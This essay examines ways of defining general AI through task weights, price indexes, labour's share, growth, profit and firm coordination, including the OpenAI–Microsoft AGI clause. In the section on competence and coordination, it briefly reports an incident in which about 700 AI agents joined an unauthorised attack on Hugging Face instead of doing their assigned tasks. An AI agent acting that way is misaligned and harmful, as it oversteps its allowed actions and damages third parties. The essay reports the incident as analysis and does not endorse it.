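The table counts what customers spend on a task, whoever does it. If the weights came only from wages, task A would have no weight once people stopped doing it, so a system would get no credit for work it had taken over completely. If the system took over all work, there would be no wages from which to calculate weights.

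Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. They compare the cost of a basket of goods in two years, but people don't buy the same basket in both. The German economists Ernst Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche proposed different solutions in the nineteenth century:

Laspeyres index = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

Here p is the price of each item, q is the quantity people buy, 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later one. The Laspeyres index uses the old basket and the Paasche index uses the new one. From the first column of the table to the second, the cost of the old basket, 60 days of A and 40 of B, falls from $10,000 to $6,300, so the Laspeyres index is 0.63. The new basket costs $6,900 and would have cost $22,000 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 0.31. The price of work has fallen by 37% on the Laspeyres index and 69% on the Paasche index.

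Both indexes are valid. The Laspeyres index is useful to someone who wants to keep buying the old basket, and the Paasche index to someone comparing the cost of what people buy now. The AI's share of the work depends on the same choice. At the old prices, its 180 days of A would be worth $18,000, or 82% of the value of all the work done soon after its arrival. At the new prices, the same work is 13% of the total.

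### Baumol's cost disease

B's weight rises in the example even though nobody gets better at B. The economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s using the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. If factory workers produce twice as much and their pay doubles, orchestras have to pay more too, or musicians will leave for better-paid work. Concerts then become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This is *Baumol's cost disease*. It describes a change over time, and the Balassa–Samuelson effect describes a similar difference between countries, where barbers earn more if the factories near them are productive.

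It can be a pleasant disease for the people whose work machines can't do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers will be far better off if AI is much better than people at the jobs it replaces, because of what happens to prices and bottlenecks. In the example, a day's pay for B at first buys one day's worth of A. Soon after the AI arrives, it buys 30. (The 60 people who have just lost their jobs would take a different view.)

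The effect on the weights depends on how easily buyers can substitute one task for another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is constant, then:

new spending ratio = old spending ratio × (change in relative price)^(1 − σ)

The ratio is spending on A divided by spending on B. A's price falls to a twentieth of its original level while B's rises by half, so A's price relative to B's falls to 1/30 of its original level. Customers buy three times as much A and the same amount of B, which implies an elasticity of about 0.32. The table varies the elasticity but keeps the same fall in relative price.

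| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in A relative to B | A's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 times | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 times | 21% |
| 1 | 30 times | 60% |
| 1.5 | 164 times | 89% |

The system still passes on the new weights only if the elasticity is above about 0.88. Customers might well switch that readily between A and B if both are kinds of entertainment. But if A is drawing up plans for houses and B is building them, cheap plans won't do much to replace bricklayers.

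Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, almost the same as in the example. They base this on estimates of how easily machines in general substitute for labour. These mostly range from 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit. They also cite the share of American business income that pays for computers and related technology, which rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. Prices fell faster than use grew, as the formula predicts when the elasticity is below 1.

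Machines' overall share of the economy can grow even as one technology's share falls, because machines keep taking on new kinds of work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models two opposing effects. Better machines shrink the share of the economy that goes to work they already do, while the spread of automation to more tasks enlarges it. The second effect is larger when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti find something similar in the past. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950. They relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, and describe this measurement as "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

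The target can therefore become harder to reach without becoming impossible. Soon after the AI arrives, half of all spending is $3,450, and A provides $900 of that. Measured by spending at that point, a later system would meet the target if it did A and about 43% of B. But if it did its part of B very cheaply, that part would become a smaller share of spending too. Suppose tasks must stay in fixed proportions, pay for the remaining human work doesn't change, and a machine costs 1% as much as a person for the same work. The machine would have to take over more than 99% of the original work before it accounted for half of spending.

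A developer's prices would also affect whether its system counts as general AI. If the company in the example charged $80 for a day of A instead of $5, and customers bought the same amount as before, A would account for $4,800 of the $8,800 spent, or 55%. The system would then pass because the company had raised its price, which would be an odd reason to call it general AI.

Wage statistics can fail to show a change in what a task is worth, because employers pay for whole jobs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job, and that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages for the rest. Jones expects the opposite for jobs in which AI automates every task,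 and gives Uber drivers as an example. A tester who divided radiologists' higher pay among their tasks by importance ratings would give scan reading more weight than before, although machines had made it cheaper.

### Work that did not exist

Baumol's argument is about existing work. Togelius also expects people to invent new work, which wouldn't be on any earlier list of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models how this happens. Automation has a *displacement effect*, in which machines take over tasks from people. New tasks in which people have the advantage have a *reinstatement effect*, which always raises labour's share of income.

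A simplified version has ten equally important tasks, and machines do four of them. After automation advances, machines do six. Then two new tasks that only people can do replace two that machines were doing. Machines are back to four tasks out of ten, though they can still do everything they could before. A score with current weights would rise from 40% to 60% and then fall back to 40%.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) linked a database of new job titles spanning eight decades to census records and found that most current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. If half of employment moved into new specialties at a steady rate over the 78 years to 2018, the rate was a little under 1% a year. At that rate, a list of specialties would miss about 8% of employment after ten years. This estimate is rough because new work doesn't arrive steadily and a new title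 may cover many old tasks.

New work may also be appearing too slowly to keep up with automation. *New Frontiers* reports that inventions which automate tasks slow the appearance of new work, and that they have reduced demand for labour by more over the past four decades. Inventions that complement people's work raise demand for labour, but that effect has not grown. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly attribute slower employment growth over three decades partly to automation displacing workers faster and new tasks creating less work for them. If this continues, the target will move away more slowly than it did for the farm machines.

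These may not be new tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks that people have always done, and treat inventions as new procedures for doing them. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Seeing a rheumatologist could likewise be a new procedure for the old task of treating painful joints. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach partly because it keeps the model simple, and say that adding new kinds of goods would be worth exploring. But "treat painful joints" is far too vague to grade in a test of AI. A tester has to describe the procedures in use, which change over time.

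A system that is general in any ordinary sense should be able to learn most of the new work. Leaving the farm helped farm workers because tractors couldn't learn office jobs. If a machine can learn a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person, inventing jobs gives people only a brief advantage. Togelius's historical pattern comes entirely from machines that lacked this ability, so it is weak evidence about a machine that has it. His objection is much stronger against a system with a fixed set of skills, such as the one that does most existing jobs but can't learn a new one.

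Requiring the system to do every new job on the day it appears would be unfair, since people can't do that either. A fairer test would include a training period, as Ng's Turing-AGI Test does. Some new jobs would still be unsuitable for the test. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 447*, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that people will turn partly to artisanal work that buyers value because a human did it. A machine would fail at this work however skilled it was, so the failure wouldn't measure its capability.

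### Tractors and top hats

An exchange on the forum LessWrong in 2025 turned on which weights to use. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, complained that OpenAI had been painfully vague about what it means to do some percentage of "all work". More than half of English workers once farmed, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines can now outperform people at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot therefore proposed adjusted weights, under which AI qualifies if it can still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy has responded to it. (The proposal also had a version based on labour's share of income.)

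A user called robo objected that this would hide the importance of a very cheap technology. In robo's example, someone in 1800 telephones 2025 and asks what share of the economy depends on mechanised farm equipment. The caller would learn that the share is tiny, as it is for top hats, and conclude that neither would matter much to humanity. Robo preferred to measure a technology's value by today's economy, and worried about a future in which AI does remote work for almost nothing while human manual work is still valuable. That future resembles the example with tasks A and B.

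ParrotRobot replied that people living in such a future wouldn't say they had AGI, because most of the work they saw around them would still need a human. Robo's definition could also be met if people spent 50 years gradually writing software that did half of today's tasks, which would feel to them like ordinary economic growth.

I̶t̶ seems to me that robo is right about importance and ParrotRobot is right about how people would use the word.

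## Definitions by economic outcome

ParrotRobot and robo disagreed about which weights to use, but both assumed that someone would first list the work. An *outcome definition* instead names an economic result, such as a level of profit or a rate of growth. General AI arrives when AI produces that result, so nobody has to list the work.

### Profits, growth and labour's share

Under a profit criterion, AI is general once it has earned, or could earn, some very large sum for its owners. A growth criterion requires AI to raise GDP growth far above its usual rate, which is about 2% a year in the United States. A labour-share criterion is based on the share of national income that goes to workers, which is about 60% in the United States. AI might count as general once it pushes that share below half.

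The labour-share criterion has some support in theory. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AGI lets computers do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, while output keeps growing as people build more computers. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 and total wages rise from 60 to 90. Workers would earn 50% more, but their share of income would fall from 60% to 9%.

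General AI could also arrive by the growth criterion without arriving by the labour-share criterion. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) discusses a story in which people keep paying for goods that humans provide. This could keep labour's share high even while the output of every other good doubled every year.

The economist Anton Korinek treats economic outcomes as signs of AI's progress rather than as a definition. In slides published by the Bank of England, he lists rapid growth and a fall in the relative value of cognitive labour among the symptoms of an AI take-off. If growth is only a symptom, AI could be general without it, which a definition based on growth would rule out.

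### The Microsoft contract

For nearly seven years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early date for AGI, while Microsoft, which went on to invest $13 billion, would benefit from a later one.

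The definition in OpenAI's charter would have been a poor basis for a lawsuit, because the two sides could have argued over which occupations to count, how to weight them and what "outperform" means. As Willison points out, a contract needs something more concrete. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

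Defining AGI as technology that can earn $100 billion in profit makes sense as a business term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn the profits OpenAI had promised its investors. The definition has very little to do with intelligence, since the threshold would have been $50 billion if OpenAI had promised them half as much.

The threshold was also less concrete than it looks, because OpenAI's systems needed only the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check what a company has already earned, but if it has earned $20 billion and says its systems could earn the other $80 billion, someone has to judge whether that forecast is plausible.

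In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed OpenAI's conflict of interest, since it would benefit from declaring AGI. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the companies revised the contract as part of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. A threshold based on a limit to investors' profits may have seemed out of place in the new company. But the passages that Willison quotes don't include the test that the panel would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition hadn't changed, so the panel may have inherited the profit threshold.

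Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies dropped the panel and relied only on fixed dates. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley conclude that this ended the AGI clause.

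Replacing the panel with a date removed the risk that a verdict would move billions of dollars in a day, but the analysts Foley interviewed gave commercial reasons for the change. One thought that it would ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft, and that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. Another thought that both companies wanted to work with more partners. The companies may have dropped the clause because the exclusive partnership no longer suited them, whatever they thought of the definition.

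### September 2026

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it could speak of AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later decide AGI was created around that time. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

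To prove the claim under the charter, OpenAI would have needed to show that Astra, with little supervision, outperforms people at more than half of paid work by some stated measure. Information Age reported two main pieces of evidence. Astra had scored highly on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and Brockman said it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed.

The second is closer to what the charter requires, since people are paid to fill in forms. But it is an example of fast work, not a comparison with professionals across the economy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, called Astra meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the test measures fluid intelligence and how efficiently a system adapts, which are only part of human intelligence. Astra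 later failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid work.

OpenAI's leaders didn't seem to agree on how much the term "AGI" meant. Altman had recently said on a podcast that it was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term."

### How much of today's work AI does

Economists at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, published a different kind of measure in the same month. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate the share of work that people or firms actually do with AI:

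AI's share of work = share of tasks that AI affects × how often people use AI for those tasks

The base-year weights are taken from each task's share of total pay in 2024. In practice they are closer to employment weights, because every worker in the model earns the same wage before AI arrives. Office, sales, professional and management jobs count as cognitive work in the model. They make up 62.4% of employment, but their share of actual pay would be higher.

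For mid-2026, the researchers put the first number at 14%. They based it on the share of each occupation's time spent on tasks for which people use Anthropic's model Claude, and gave half weight to work in which Claude only assists. They put the second number at 10%. Surveys from late 2025 found that 18% of firms used AI, but most of those firms used it for only some of their work. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.4% of all work, or about 2.2% of cognitive work.

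This estimate is rough and probably low, because it counts no AI work in tasks with little Claude use. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, AI would have been doing far less than half of paid work when Huang said that AGI had arrived.

Korinek and colleagues then work out what would happen by 2030 in three scenarios. They don't attach probabilities to them.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
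|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI's share of cognitive work | 2.2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP growth per year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows more than seven times as fast as it would without AI, and labour's share of income falls below half. Most people who favour a growth or labour-share criterion would presumably accept this as the arrival of general AI. But AI does only 30% of all work and slightly less than half of cognitive work. The charter's definition concerns what AI can do, not how much people use it, but AI can do only half of all tasks in this scenario. A system could therefore transform the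 economy without outperforming people at "most" of its work. AI's share of tasks is limited partly because the model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI never takes over physical tasks.

The model also shows why labour's share is a poor measure of how capable AI is. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI. Their total pay is therefore almost unchanged (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598, compared with 0.6), and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. How much they get depends partly on how quickly firms can build more computers and other equipment, and partly on whether AI replaces workers or assists them. To a first approximation, the same cost saving raises productivity equally in both cases, but labour's share falls much more when AI does the work alone.

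### Competence and coordination

A month later, Google DeepMind researchers working on a project called The Economics of Intelligence argued that studies of AI's economic effects should look at firms instead of single workers or tasks. One of the researchers is Shane Legg, co-author of *Universal Intelligence*. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish *competence*, skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from *coordination*, the ability to work well with others.

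Their main example has coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite skills. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, when working alone, because bad writing spoils good code. A writer with the opposite skills has the same competence. A firm with equal numbers of both has an average skill of 5 at each task and a competence of 5. An AI system with a skill of 3 at both tasks would have a competence of 3, so it would outperform each of these people but not their firm. Outperforming humans one at a time, as GDPval and most other tests require, may not be enough to replace them.

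Competence raises the output of each worker, while coordination determines how large a firm can usefully get. In the example, the best size is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The best firm size is six workers when coordination is 0.75, about 57 when it is 0.97, and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each worker produces more as the firm grows. Human firms stay below this threshold because people have limited attention and lose information whenever they hand over work. Copies of an AI system might reach it, since they can share everything they know.

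Imas and colleagues define four stages of AI by its competence and coordination. *Minimal AGI* at least matches the average person working alone in both. The other three stages depend on whether AI beats every human at every task and whether its coordination is above 1.

| Stage | Best at every task? | Coordination above 1? | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | No | No | Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
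| Supercompetent AI | Yes | No | AI firms stay small, and human coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | No | Yes | One giant AI firm supplies the larger market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Yes | Yes | One giant AI firm supplies the larger market, and all coordinators lose their jobs |

These are capability thresholds, but the researchers chose them for their economic effects, so the proposal is a compromise between a test and an outcome definition. It also shows that different economic outcomes can occur at different times. Minimal AGI lowers pay without anyone losing a job, and Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

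Employment can also change suddenly. In one version of the example, AI gradually gets better at coordination while its other skills stay the same. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up only of AI become cheaper and all 12 lose them. Someone who defined general AI by lost jobs would see no sign of it until a tiny improvement led them to conclude that it had arrived.

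The numbers come from a formula that Imas and colleagues admit is somewhat "ad hoc", and they don't present the results as forecasts. There is also no established way to measure an AI system's coordination on this scale. They cite evidence that current systems coordinate badly, including a study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They also cite an incident in July 2026 as a breakdown. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face instead of doing their assigned tasks. This evidence is more ambiguous, because the agents managed to organise an attack.

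### A banned system and a weak monopoly

Suppose a company builds a system that can do every job better than people, and the government bans it on the day it is finished. The system earns nothing, GDP doesn't change and workers keep their share of income, so by all three outcome criteria, general AI hasn't arrived. If the government lifts the ban a year later, the system becomes general AI under these criteria without any change to its abilities. The system would also fail the criteria if the company kept it secret or used it only for safety research.

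Korinek and colleagues' measure has this property too. If AI could do half of all tasks but nobody used it, its share of work would be 50% × 0, or zero. Zero is the right result for a measure of AI's present effect on the economy, but it would be dangerous to use the same measure to judge what a company has in its laboratory, where a government might most want to know about a powerful system.

The Microsoft contract partly avoided this problem by requiring only the ability to generate profits, which a banned system could have. But to decide whether it did, the panel would have had to estimate what the system could earn if it were legal, which means testing what it can do.

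Suppose a government requires 100 million taxpayers to file their annual returns with one company's mediocre AI program. If the company charges $150 a return and spends $50, it makes $10 billion in profit a year and reaches $100 billion after ten years. The program would then meet the profit criterion for general AI, even though it only fills in tax forms.

Growth is a much better criterion here, because forcing people to buy a bad program doesn't make the economy grow faster. Labour's share would hardly change either, since $10 billion is only about 0.03% of American GDP. But if many industries had monopolies like this, profits could rise at workers' expense without any capable AI.

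A profit criterion can also fail to recognize superintelligence. In Imas and colleagues' model, competition forces every firm to break even, including the giant one that superintelligence makes possible. Its customers get very cheap goods, but the firm could never make $100 billion in profit. The columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023 that OpenAI might pay its investors their capped return, then solve all of humanity's problems and end capitalism.

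Some systems that look weak individually may deserve to pass. In the DeepMind example, coordinators are the worst at both coding and writing and would earn only 0.70 alone, but they earn 2.41 in a firm because they make everyone else more productive. AI agents with ordinary skills and excellent coordination could also take over a large market without any help from the law. Measuring what firms produce would capture this ability, which a test of single agents would miss.

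### Are outcomes harder to game?

Defenders of outcome definitions can reply that any test is worse, because a developer can train its model on similar questions, choose a favourable setup or leave out a poor result. Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher who criticised the charter's focus on economic value, also told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows only that a model does well on that benchmark. Customers are harder to fool for long because they lose money when the work is bad, and a company cannot train a model to inflate GDP figures the way it can inflate a test score.

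This is a good argument for growth but a weaker one for profit. A company can increase its profits by raising prices, cutting research or lobbying for a monopoly. If the contract counts potential profits, the company can also produce an optimistic forecast. The AGI clause gave OpenAI a reason to produce such a forecast and Microsoft a reason to object to it.

Growth is hard for a company to manipulate partly because many other things affect it, but this also makes it hard to tell how much growth is due to AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the economy is on, but that unrelated shocks could hide the early signs. Growth in the substantial scenario is 5.4%, only a little above the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, during the dot-com boom. Changes in labour's share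 are also hard to attribute to AI, because the share falls by about four percentage points in that scenario, slightly less than it fell in the four decades after 1980, mostly before language models existed.

A growth rate of 15.4% would be much harder to explain without AI, but the definition would be of little use as a warning by then. In the extreme scenario, nearly 12% of workers are already unemployed when growth reaches that level.
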